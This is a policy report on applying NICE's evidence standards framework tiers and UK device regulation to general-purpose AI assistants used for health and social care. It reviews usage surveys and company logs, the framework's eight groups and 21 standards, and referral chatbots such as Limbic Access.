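# Using digital health evidence tiers to evaluate general-purpose AI assistants in health and social care

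## What evidence tiers are and why general-purpose assistants raise a problem

Evidence tiers are a tool of health technology assessment, which evaluates whether a health product works well enough for its cost to be worth buying or reimbursing. Assessors sort digital products by their purpose and the harm they could do, and ask for stronger evidence in the higher tiers. An assessor would want good studies of software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke, but little evidence for software that manages staff rotas. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the tiers in its evidence standards framework (ESF). General-purpose assistants are AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot that answer open-ended requests and have no single medical task. They are in none of the tiers, although people ask them health questions every day.

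Limbic Access fits the scheme. It is a chatbot for people who want to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's programme for anxiety and depression. On the programme's Surrey website, it greets visitors and takes them through the referral, according to Surrey and Borders Partnership (2023), the NHS trust that runs the site. It collects contact details, symptoms and scores on standard questionnaires, and sends a report to the clinician who will do the assessment. According to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), about 40% of Talking Therapies services use it, at £4.20 to £6.59 per referral. NICE compared it with referral without such a tool, found the risk low and the evidence limited but encouraging, and let the NHS use it for three years while the company gathers more evidence. If the company does not, NICE may withdraw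 its guidance. Limbic Access can also suggest which disorder a person may have, but NICE did not evaluate that function because the programme's manual reserves such labels for a clinician.

A man looks after his mother, who has dementia, at home. When she is awake and distressed at two in the morning, he asks the assistant on his phone whether she could have an infection, and then whether she can have another of her sleeping tablets. Later, when she has settled, he asks how other people cope. The man is invented, but his situation is fairly ordinary. Microsoft's *Health Check*, a summary of how people use Copilot for health, reports that symptom questions rise at night and that some users ask on behalf of others. No health service bought the assistant for him, and nobody has agreed what to measure it against or who should collect the evidence. This is informal use, meaning use for health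 or social care that no health or care organisation has bought, approved or supervised.

### Regulation and assessment

NICE calls products like Limbic Access digital health technologies (DHTs), which its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) defines as digital products intended to benefit people or the wider health and social care system. Before a DHT reaches patients through the NHS, it normally goes through regulation, which determines whether a company may sell it as a medical device, and assessment, which determines whether the health service should spend money on it.

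The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Its process starts with qualification, the legal decision whether a product is a medical device, which depends on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A product that qualifies then goes through classification, which assigns it to Class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk. The class determines which regulatory duties apply. Limbic Access is in Class IIa.

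Both decisions depend on the intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer says a product is for, including who should use it, when and how. Under UK law, the label, instructions and promotional material establish this purpose. As a rule of thumb, the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) says a purpose is probably unsuitable if nobody could run a trial to show that the product achieves it. Its example is a fictional eye-scan program that trained optometrists use, on named scanners, to help identify early diabetic eye disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. The program catches at least 97% of cases and correctly clears at least 88% of people without the disease. A researcher could test every part of that statement, but a promise to help with whatever the user asks specifies no outcome that a trial could measure.

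NICE defines intended purpose slightly more widely than the law does, because it also considers how people are generally likely to use the technology. How far actual use can override a company's stated purpose is legally disputed.

Unintended use is use outside the intended purpose, whether or not the manufacturer could have foreseen it. For medical devices, it is also called off-label use. The MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* gives one example in which a contact lens solution meant for use after surgery was used during surgery and damaged the patient's cornea. People who depart from the instructions without the manufacturer's approval do so at their own risk. But the idea of off-label use does not apply to an assistant with no stated medical purpose, because there is no label to depart from.

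Regulation of medical devices continues after sale through post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and review of safety and performance data on products in use. Stricter British rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They require device manufacturers to write a surveillance plan in proportion to the risk, gather data throughout the device's lifetime and report serious incidents, according to the MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025). Makers of products that do not qualify as devices have no such duties. Regulators, clinicians and companies discussed this exemption in February 2026 at a workshop on language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. Participants favoured some form of oversight for non-device products too, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*,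 which is a record of the discussion and not agency policy. The regulatory system is also being reformed. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

Health technology assessment, the other gate, exists because a lawful and safe device may help patients no more than what they had before. Assessors measure a product against a comparator, such as usual care, a web search or no help. For the man with the distressed mother, the comparator might be a telephone advice line, a search engine or waiting until the surgery opens, and an assistant could look good against one and poor against another. Assessors also want real-world evidence, which comes from ordinary use rather than a trial or laboratory test, because a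 tool that does well with volunteers in a study can still fail in a busy service.

NICE carries out full evaluations itself. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues, describes an Early Use route for products that are starting to gather evidence and a Routine Use route for those further along. The ESF is for buyers who have to judge a product on their own. NHS products also go through technical checks on matters such as clinical safety and data protection. NHS England simplified these checks in February 2026 and brought them closer to NICE's approach, according to HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026).

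Many digital health technologies fall outside device law but are still covered by the ESF, according to the user guide to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*. This is the main reason to think the tiers might suit assistants. However, assessment only puts pressure on companies that want something from the health service. When NICE evaluated Limbic Access, it also planned to evaluate a rival called AskFirst, but the maker supplied no information, NICE found none elsewhere, and the committee made no recommendation. That outcome hurts a company that hopes to sell to the NHS but matters little to one that deals directly with the public.

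### Why NICE wrote the framework

NHS England commissioned the ESF because apps were reaching the market with little evidence behind them and no standard way to evaluate them. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) gives the account of the framework's developers. Traditional assessment relies on published studies, which take time and money to produce, while digital products have short development cycles. One review had counted 45 frameworks for mobile medical apps from 2011 to 2016. The developers searched the literature for schemes that met NHS England's six requirements and found eight that met some of them, but none defined the evidence standards a product had to meet.

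The team then held 13 workshops with more than 150 people from 95 organisations. It published a trial version in December 2018 and version 1.0 in March 2019, which is why both years appear as the framework's date.

The framework is for commissioners (the bodies that decide which products and services the health and care system buys) and for companies that want to sell to them. NHS England asked for a framework that commissioners could use without expertise in assessment, medicine or information technology. Companies can use it to learn what evidence buyers will expect. Its use is voluntary, and meeting its 21 standards does not give a product NICE's endorsement or regulatory approval. In the ESF, NICE defines a company as a commercial entity that sells, or plans to sell, a DHT to a healthcare provider. Read strictly, this definition excludes firms that sell only to the public.

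The first revision, in April 2021, mostly clarified the framework. NICE renamed the tiers, previously 1, 2, 3a and 3b, so that readers would not confuse them with the MHRA's device classes, and gave clearer advice on which products belong in each tier. It announced these changes in *A refreshed evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*.

The August 2022 revision admitted AI that changes continuously in use and added standards on design and deployment. The original had excluded such AI but accepted fixed algorithms, including those that a developer updates from time to time. The revision also moved the tiers closer to device law. The original team had considered following the device classes but sorted products by function instead, because device marking concerned safety while the ESF concerned effectiveness, and because many DHTs were not devices. In 2022 NICE sorted products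 by intended purpose and arranged the tiers so that most regulated devices would fall in the highest tier.

The change from function to intended purpose may make little difference for an app that does what its label claims. It could make a large difference for an assistant, because anyone can observe what the assistant does, but its medical purpose may not be written down. NICE last updated the text in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expects to update it next after the MHRA reforms its software rules.

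### More risk, more evidence

In every version, the more harm a product could do, the stronger its evidence should be. Tier A covers services for the health system itself, tier B covers communication, diaries and general information, and tier C covers products that inform or drive clinical management, diagnose or treat. The tiers are based on potential risk, so a product can belong in tier C without having harmed anyone. In the version that Unsworth and colleagues describe, tier A products needed no published evidence and the highest-risk products needed published comparative studies. A product with several functions was placed in the tier of its riskiest function. Larger financial commitments required fuller economic analysis.

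The case for evidence tiers is practical. Trials are expensive, and requiring one for a mood diary would keep a cheap and probably harmless product from people who might like it. But it would be reckless to accept user satisfaction as proof that a diagnostic tool works. NICE said it aimed to set levels of evidence that companies could realistically reach and that would still give the health system confidence.

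The original team knew that a product's function did not capture all of its risk, so they added questions about context: whether the intended users were children or at-risk adults, how serious a failure could be, and whether a professional would regularly support the user. The answers could push a product towards stricter standards within its tier. The night-time conversation would worry an assessor on most of these points, because a frail woman's health was at stake, a sedative was under discussion and no professional was present.

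### How an assistant differs from an app

A conventional health app offers a limited set of screens and questions. Its developer writes or approves the content, and a reviewer can check it before release. A general-purpose assistant runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, which writes a new reply each time. The user can enter anything, including a photographed prescription or a rambling account that omits the important symptom, so reviewers cannot test every possible input. The model usually picks its words partly by chance, and its answer to the same question can change from one day to the next or after a small change in phrasing. According to the MHRA workshop report, the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model produces.

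Developers also replace or adjust the model often, sometimes without changing the product name, so even a careful study may be of a version that hardly anyone still uses. The ESF allows for changing software by having the company and the evaluator agree a plan to track performance over time, but when people use an assistant informally, there is no evaluator to agree a plan with.

The lack of a single task may be the hardest difference to accommodate. In its guidance on intended purpose, the MHRA already sees a problem in a much milder case, a program that uses health records to predict several unrelated events, such as sepsis and cardiac arrest, each in its own module. Each module has a clear purpose, but the program has no sensible overall purpose for a trial to assess, and the manufacturer must supply evidence for every module. An assistant has no such modules, and in the carer's case it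 moved from possible infection to medication to emotional support within one conversation without anyone switching modes.

Language models can still pass through the gates. One of the products at the MHRA workshop was TORTUS, a language-model tool that transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, which its maker has declared a Class I device. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, TORTUS has a manufacturer that has stated a clinical purpose for it and accepted the duties that follow.

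Whether evidence tiers could work for general-purpose assistants depends on three questions. Can an assessor assign a tier to a product with no stated medical purpose and no single task? Can anyone produce the evidence that tier would require when the software may change before a trial ends? If the evidence exists, can anyone make the company, or a health service that never bought the product, act on it?

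## Surveys and usage records of assistants in health and social care

The evidence on informal use comes from AI companies, which count health questions in their own logs, and from surveys, which depend on what people remember. To choose a tier, an assessor would need to know what people ask assistants about and what they do with the answers, but the volume of use is better known. OpenAI published the widely cited figure that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Another widely cited figure, that Microsoft's Copilot receives 50 million health questions a day, is a misreading of what Microsoft published.

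### Where the large numbers come from

The 230 million figure dates from 7 January 2026 and comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a separate section of ChatGPT for health conversations. OpenAI analysed conversations after removing identifying details and counted people who asked about "health and wellness". It did not define wellness, so the count may include people who asked for a marathon training plan as well as those who asked about chest pain. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report from the same week, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day. If both counts are right, the average weekly user asks about health on one or two days a week.

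OpenAI repeated the figure of 230 million on 18 June in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Five weeks later, it reported more than 300 million in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), without explaining how it arrived at the new number. Health use probably did not grow by 30% in five weeks, and the June announcement may have reused the January count.

Microsoft's figure of 50 million questions covers all its consumer products, "including Bing and Copilot", according to Microsoft's *Health Check*. Bing is a search engine, and Microsoft does not break down the total, so Copilot's share is unknown. Microsoft later raised the figure to "well over" 50 million, again for its consumer products together. Digital Health Insights' trade article *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) attributes all 50 million questions to Copilot. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health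 Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) also changes the original claim, reporting OpenAI's count of 300 million people a week as 300 million questions.

OpenAI counts people and Microsoft counts questions, so the two totals cannot sensibly be added or ranked. Neither company gives a figure for Britain or reports an outside audit of its categories.

Independent researchers can study conversations that users donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The share of conversations about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. OpenAI reports a roughly similar share worldwide, more than 5%, but it counts messages, and a conversation can contain many of them. The donors came from a crowdworking site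 and do not represent their countries, and people with very private health conversations may have declined to take part.

### What people ask about

The most detailed breakdown, also from Microsoft, is *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026). It uses a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, excluding business and education accounts. About 22% came from the United States. A language model gave each conversation one of 12 labels, and another step grouped short summaries of the conversations into topics. No researcher read the originals. The company's clinical scientists checked a sample of the labels and agreed with the model, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

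General information was the largest category, at about 40%. Symptoms and test results accounted for 10.9%, fitness and lifestyle for 9%, and finding care, insurance and benefits for 5.8%. The general category is large partly because of the classification method. If someone asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying whether they take it, the model classifies the question as general information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore treat their count of personal questions, nearly one in five conversations, as a minimum.

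Explaining laboratory or scan results makes up 12.8% of the symptoms category in these records, or about 1.4% of all health conversations. But KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 19% of American adults had used AI in the past year to explain a test, a result or a diagnosis. Both figures can be right, because most people have few tests in a year and many more occasions to ask about food or exercise. The number of people is probably a better guide to potential harm than the share of conversations.

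A third of symptom questions on Copilot concern new or unexpected symptoms, and another 15% concern recurring ones. Microsoft has no separate label for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. KFF asked about it in a survey, and 16% of adults said they had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Microsoft's categories give no single total for medicines because the topic is spread across several of them. How treatments and medicines work is the largest topic under general information, medicines and supplements are the largest under existing conditions, and side effects and interactions appear under symptoms. Google has published themes without counts. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) uses template questions based on common patterns in the Gemini app. One is whether a particular medicine is safe with a particular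 condition, which is roughly what the man in the earlier example wants to know about his mother's sleeping tablets.

Emotional support makes up 3.4% of Copilot's health traffic in the daytime and 5.2% at night. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the donated ChatGPT conversations with Microsoft's categories and found that its share ranged from 1.8% in Nigeria to 17.2% in Brazil, so a global average would be of little use to a British assessor. Again, more people use AI this way than the share of traffic might suggest. KFF found that 16% of US adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion.

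Requests for help with paperwork are harder to classify. OpenAI reports that users send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. On Copilot, help with medical paperwork and proof of eligibility makes up 11.5% of conversations about finding and using care, and a separate category covers medical forms, letters and notes. Microsoft uses "benefits" to mean insurance cover. A British carer's request for help claiming Attendance Allowance, a state benefit for older people who need care, would not obviously fit any of Microsoft's categories.

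People also ask health questions while using assistants for other tasks. Among early testers of ChatGPT's separate health section, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, for instance while people were planning meals. OpenAI responded by letting users in the United States draw on their connected medical records anywhere in ChatGPT. An evaluation of the health section alone would have missed most health conversations, even among people who had access to it.

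### Instead of care or alongside it

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) is the most useful survey for Britain because it asked people directly whether they had used a chatbot in place of the NHS. A smaller poll in Ipsos' *27% of Britons say they have a lot or moderate amount of health anxiety* (2026) asked what people did next. The table lists both with the KFF survey and one by OpenAI.

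| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | 24–30 March 2026 | 2,093 UK adults, online panel | Chatbot use for health advice "instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service", or in addition to it | 15% instead, 25% in addition |
| Ipsos | 7–8 January 2026 | 1,058 online adults in Great Britain, aged 18–75 | Use of an AI chatbot for information about one's own health | 28% |
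| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults, online and by phone | Use of AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| OpenAI | Not given; published January 2026 | Described as US adults | Use of AI tools for health or healthcare in the past three months | Three in five |

OpenAI's result is nearly double KFF's, although it covers a much shorter period. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), a news report, describes OpenAI's survey as one of ChatGPT users, which likely explains the difference. If so, the survey cannot show how many American adults use AI for health. KFF recruited most of its respondents by random sampling and interviewed some by phone, so its figure is much more reliable. KFF may still have missed some use, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results and people may not think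 of reading these as using AI.

The two percentages from King's College London overlap, since respondents could choose both answers. The question also did not specify a period, so someone who once asked about a sore throat counts the same as someone who has stopped seeing a doctor. For mental health, 10% of the public had used a chatbot instead of seeing a trained professional, and 10% had used one in addition to seeing a professional.

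King's College London then questioned the 866 people who had used a chatbot for health or mental health. Of these, 76% said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, but 21% had decided against seeking such advice "because of something an AI chatbot said". This is the most worrying result in the British surveys, though the survey does not show which of these people rightly stayed at home and which should have gone to hospital.

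What these people would have done without a chatbot also matters, and many would not have seen a GP anyway. *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP about a health concern in the last year* reports an Ipsos survey for the Health Foundation, a research charity. In December 2025, 48% of the UK public said they had delayed or avoided contacting their GP practice in the past year. The survey, which supplied evidence to the national commission on AI in healthcare, also found that use of consumer chatbots for health advice was already widespread, especially among younger people, but that people trusted them less than traditional sources. Trust was much higher when the NHS or a health professional provided the AI.

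Web search is another possible comparator, and Ipsos asked about both chatbots and search in its January poll. After using a chatbot, 27% of users decided they did not need a GP appointment, compared with 26% of people who looked up symptoms online. However, 26% of chatbot users decided to book an appointment, compared with 35% of those who searched online. Chatbots may reassure people more than websites do, but it seems at least as likely that people take different problems to them, and the chatbot results come from only about 300 respondents. Search also remains the more common starting point, and YouGov found that 26% of UK adults turn to a search engine first for health information.

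Difficulty getting care explains some of the use but probably not most of it. In the King's College London survey, where users could choose three reasons, 46% chose convenience, 45% curiosity and 39% uncertainty about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they were waiting too long for NHS services. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) instead reports that people generally turned to AI because they could not get NHS care or had had a bad experience of it. Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views in England, based this on feedback people had sent in, and people with a complaint are more likely to write. In the United States, 38% of AI health users under 30 told KFF that having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for using it, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

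OpenAI presents the timing of conversations as further evidence of poor access. Seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. However, those hours cover only nine of the 24 in a day, so 63% of conversations would fall outside them if they were spread evenly around the clock. People sleep for part of that time, so conversations are probably concentrated in the evening, but less than a reader might infer from "seven in ten".

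KFF found that 58% of people who asked an assistant about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Among users, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. In the King's College London survey, 59% thought their use of assistants was good for their physical health.

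None of these surveys and usage records measures health outcomes. People can judge whether an answer was quick and clear, but someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may be satisfied until their illness gets worse. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could see what people asked, but not whether they sought care afterwards or got better. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model grade the safety of ChatGPT's answers, but they describe the grades as measures of risk rather than actual harm.

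### Health staff, care workers and carers

Staff also use assistants, sometimes informally. King's College London cites a 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, in which 28% of GPs said they used AI in their clinical practice, including for administration, and 8% used it for clinical decisions. In the United States, OpenAI cites a survey in which 46% of nurses used generative AI at work at least weekly. These figures do not separate tools bought by an employer from assistants that staff open on their own phones, and only the second would be informal use. Data on attitudes are easier to find. The Health Foundation reports that 80% of NHS staff support the use of AI in patient care, compared with 54% of the public, but support is a poor guide to what staff do at work.

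The data on social care are much thinner. King's College London compares people who work in the NHS with everyone else, so a care worker employed by a private home counts among everyone else. If she uses Copilot on a work account to draft a care plan, the document that sets out how staff should look after a resident, Costa-Gomes and colleagues exclude the conversation. If she uses her own account, it may be classed as medical paperwork, together with patients' letters and insurance forms. That category peaks on desktop computers during working hours, which suggests that some of it is part of people's jobs, but the records don't show how much is care work. The study began with conversations that Microsoft had already classed as health and fitness, so it may miss a social worker who asks for help with an assessment of someone's housing and money.

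This gap matters for an assessment because the resident may not know that an assistant helped to write the plan, and other staff will act on the plan without having seen the conversation. An informal tool can therefore affect the care of someone who never chose to use it, and a survey of chatbot users would not include that person.

Unpaid carers are somewhat more visible. One in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or existing conditions, or roughly 3% of all health conversations, concerns someone other than the user. Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention children, ageing parents and partners but do not publish separate figures for them, so the data do not distinguish a parent with a feverish baby from a man caring for his mother with dementia. Of the conversations about emotional wellbeing, 11.5% concern how to support a child, friend or relative. The researchers warn that people who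 ask on behalf of a dependant may give less accurate or complete information, which seems right, since a carer can report only what he sees or what the other person can tell him.

In the donated ChatGPT conversations, women asked about dependants far more often than men did in Nigeria (11% of women's health conversations against 1% of men's), Brazil (6% against 1%) and Pakistan (9% against 4%). In India the figure was 3% for both. Such questions were most common among people aged 26 to 35, so many were probably about young children. We may therefore learn fairly little from them about the care of frail parents in England.

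OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital and largely recovered. The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts* describes another family, who used a shared ChatGPT project to pool what various doctors and nurses had told them about a father's illness. An OpenAI finance executive responded that such stories are not "edge cases". They may well be common, but he gave no count, and OpenAI has little reason to publicise cases that went badly.

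Giving each conversation a single label also hides some of a carer's riskier messages. Microsoft labels the conversation as a whole. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella label every message, then give the conversation its most frequent health label. If the man with the distressed mother sends one message about a second sleeping tablet and six about how other people cope, his conversation is counted as emotional wellbeing. NICE's original rule instead based the tier on the riskiest function. Anyone using these logs to choose a tier would have to go back to the individual messages.

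Isolated older people are the hardest group to find in these surveys. King's College London reports that 46% of people aged 65 and over have used a chatbot, compared with 92% of those aged 25 to 34, but it recruited online, which probably makes the older figure too high. KFF, which also reached people by phone, found that 8% of adults aged 50 and over had used AI for mental health information, but it did not report results for people who live alone. It also put 80-year-olds in the same age group as 50-year-olds, and the Ipsos poll did not include people as old as 80.

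## What the published frameworks require

Even an assessor who knew exactly what people ask an assistant would still have to match that use to a category in the ESF. NICE divides the three tiers into eight groups and gives examples of products that do and do not belong in each. The tier determines which standards apply, and within tier C the group determines what kind of study a company needs. The classification therefore largely determines how much the company must spend on evidence.

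### The eight groups

| Tier and group | What the product does | Example | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: system service | Saves money or staff time, with no health outcome likely to be measurable in individual patients | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice about the patient | Early warning systems that monitor vital signs |
| B: communicating about health and care | Carries messages between people who use services and professionals, carers or peers | Instant messaging for health and social care | Products with clinical content of their own, such as a therapy programme for depression |
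| B: health and care diaries | Lets people record information that stays with them | Mood diary | Diaries that automatically share entries to inform care decisions |
| B: promoting good health | Gives general information that is not personalised | Aid to good sleep habits | Products described as a treatment for a diagnosed condition |
| C: inform clinical management | Sends data to a professional or carer for later use, or gives personalised guidance on healthy living | Blood pressure record that a clinician reviews later | Monitoring that triggers immediate or near-term action |
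| C: drive clinical management | Helps with treatment or diagnosis, decides urgency, finds early signs of disease or predicts risk | Heart-rate analysis that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm | Triage that does not affect care or access to it |
| C: diagnose a condition | Provides information for immediate or near-term action to diagnose, screen or detect | Scan analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke | General health or wellness advice |
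| C: treat a condition | Provides therapy, or information for immediate or near-term treatment or prevention | Phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper | General health or wellness advice |

A product's tier depends more on its stated purpose than on its subject. In the user guide to the ESF, NICE places an app with mindfulness courses and relaxing sleep music in tier B, and a self-help programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in tier C. Both are for people who want to sleep better, but only the therapy programme is intended to treat a condition, so only its maker has to produce evidence of effectiveness.

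Personalisation also moves a product to a higher tier. An app that gives general advice about exercise belongs in tier B, but one that tailors the advice to an individual belongs in tier C, even if that person is healthy. Tier C is therefore wider than its clinical group names suggest.

Some boundaries are hard to apply. NICE places an app for managing diabetes, with tracking and diary options, in tier C, but an app for tracking breast cancer treatment and recording fatigue, appetite and pain in tier B. Perhaps the diabetes app sends its data to a professional and the cancer app doesn't, but NICE's one-line descriptions are too brief to confirm this. Triage tools are also hard to classify. NICE puts triage that affects someone's care in the "drive" group, but excludes from that group anything that triggers immediate or near-term action. A tool that tells a person with chest pain to go to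 hospital now would meet both the criterion and the exclusion.

For products that do several things, the user guide provides three rules:

- If a product's purposes fall into different tiers, the highest tier applies.
- If they fall into different groups within one tier, the highest group that the buyer is considering applies.
- If a website or other platform gives access to separate programmes, the assessor evaluates each programme separately, because different people may use them and the relevant health outcomes differ.

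An assessor can apply the three rules only if somebody can list the product's purposes. Before choosing a tier, the assessor also has to decide whether the product is in the framework's scope. The product should have a medical, wellness or efficiency purpose, offer value to the health and care system, and be likely to be commissioned in the UK. Surgical robots, software embedded in a medical device and products for training professionals are out of scope.

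### Suggested device classes

NICE based the four tier C groups on a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, of which the MHRA is a member. The forum classifies software by the importance of its information to a clinical decision and by the seriousness of the patient's condition. The ESF's groups reflect only the importance of the information, and NICE deals with seriousness in the evidence standards. NICE combines the two in a table that suggests a likely device class:

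| Tier C group | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Class I | Class I | Class IIa |
| Drive | Class I | Class IIa | Class IIb |
| Diagnose | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |
| Treat | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |

A critical condition is roughly one in which quick and accurate action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or serious deterioration. Software that helps a clinician choose a treatment for a minor complaint would probably be in Class I, and software that diagnoses strokes would probably be in Class III. NICE presents the table only as a potential mapping. The actual class may also depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, how much professional oversight there is and how easily someone can check the software's calculations.

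A product in a low device class can still belong in a high evidence tier. Tier C can include Class I products and some simple calculators that may not be medical devices at all. Their makers face light regulation but still have to show that the product works if they want to follow the ESF.

### The 21 standards

The standards are in five groups, which cover a product from design to deployment. The last three columns show how many standards apply in each tier.

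| Family | Standards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design factors | 1 safety and quality rules; 2 acceptability to users; 3 environmental sustainability; 4 inequalities and bias; 5 data practices; 6 professional oversight; 7 reliable health information; 8 credibility with UK professionals; 9 safeguarding | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Describing value | 10 intended purpose and target population; 11 current care; 12 care with the product; 13 expected effects on health, costs and resources | 4 | 4 | 4 |
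| Demonstrating performance | 14 effectiveness; 15 real-world evidence; 16 plan for monitoring use and performance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Delivering value | 17 budget impact; 18 cost-effectiveness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment considerations | 19 requirements for deployment; 20 communication, consent and training; 21 ability to operate at scale | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 17 | 20 | 21 |

Two of the standards are conditional. Standard 9 applies only if the product is for vulnerable people, such as children or at-risk adults, or lets users communicate with one another. Standard 18 applies only if the product would cost a lot relative to the buyer's budget and priorities. The maker of a cheap mood diary for the general adult population would therefore have to meet 18 standards rather than 20.

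Several design standards cover things a buyer could not learn by trying the product. Under standard 5, a company should be able to identify the datasets it used to train and validate its software, explain how it labelled them and show how well they represent the intended patients. Under standard 6, the company must define the level of professional oversight it expects, which might range from an expert reviewing every output to one looking at trends from time to time. Oversight may need to be closer when failure would have more serious consequences. Under standard 7, the company needs a process for keeping health information accurate, in line with sources such as NICE guidance, and sufficiently comprehensive. Relevant experts should review the information at set intervals, such as every year.

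The standards on value require the company to compare its product with current care. The company maps current care step by step, shows which step the product would replace or add to, and estimates the effects on patients and budgets. If a product is too new for numerical estimates, NICE accepts a description in words. The budget analysis usually covers the next five years and includes the costs of training and computer systems as well as the product's price.

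NICE included the deployment standards because many products that rely on data need recalibration at each new site. For example, software that analyses scans may give slightly different results with a different model of scanner. The company therefore has to describe the data its product needs and how it handles missing data. It also has to explain to staff and patients how to interpret the outputs, and test whether its servers can support the expected number of users.

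### What separates tier B from tier C

Standard 14 is the only standard that applies in tier C but not in tier B. It requires evidence that the product is effective, and NICE accepts different studies for each group:

- **Inform:** real-world evaluations of clinical usefulness, or studies of test accuracy for diagnostic products.
- **Drive:** at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK that shows improvement in a relevant outcome, such as patients' health, test accuracy or time to diagnosis. The study may test accuracy, measure agreement with current tests, try the product as an intervention or follow patients forward in time.
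- **Diagnose:** at least one high-quality study of the product itself, which may measure accuracy against a reference standard or agreement with current practice.
- **Treat:** at least one high-quality study that tries the product as an intervention in a setting relevant to the UK and shows improvement in outcomes that matter clinically or to patients. NICE prefers a randomised trial where one is appropriate but may accept a good real-world comparison. The comparator should reflect current NHS care.

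A diagnostic product can detect a disease correctly without changing anyone's treatment, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it is useful. The company may also need to link its results to other research on what happens to patients after diagnosis. NICE prefers studies of the exact product, and a company that uses evidence from a similar product has to explain why it applies to its own. For critical conditions, NICE accepts less uncertainty. But standard 14 sets no minimum sample size, length of follow-up or level of accuracy, which leaves a lot to the judgement of local buyers.

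A company with a tier B product doesn't have to meet standard 14 but must still supply real-world evidence under standard 15, which applies in every tier. NICE looks for a successful pilot in the UK health and care system. The evidence may include a statement from the pilot site that people found the product acceptable and used it as expected, and that it improved outcomes without unintended harm. Such a statement costs much less than a trial but is much weaker evidence, because a pilot site may have nothing to compare its results with. For AI products, a buyer can also run the software in "silent mode", feeding it local data and checking its outputs without using them in anyone's care.

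Under Standard 16, the company and the evaluator agree how to measure the product's use after purchase and, where appropriate, its outcomes. If the product is likely to change, they also agree how the company will report changes in performance. Their plan may cover the timing of updates, the source of new training data, checks for worse performance in particular groups of people, and whether anyone independent will review the results. NICE does not specify how large a decline should prompt action, but it does say that the product should be evaluated again if its intended purpose changes, or if new functions change its purpose and ESF group.

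Companies at an earlier stage can use a reduced set of 16 standards to join a programme that helps them gather evidence. NICE removed the standards on effectiveness, real-world evidence, budget impact, cost-effectiveness and scale, which a young company would find hardest to meet. As a result, tiers B and C have identical lists at this stage. The company must still have any regulatory approval its product needs, and it should be able to produce the missing evidence by the end of the programme.

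### Two referral chatbots

NICE's recommendation of two chatbots, Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, shows how evaluation can work when a product has a clear task. The recommendation came from an early value assessment, a national evaluation for products with limited evidence. NICE does not use the ESF to write its own guidance, but the committee relied on many of the same elements, including a defined use, a comparator and a plan to collect data.

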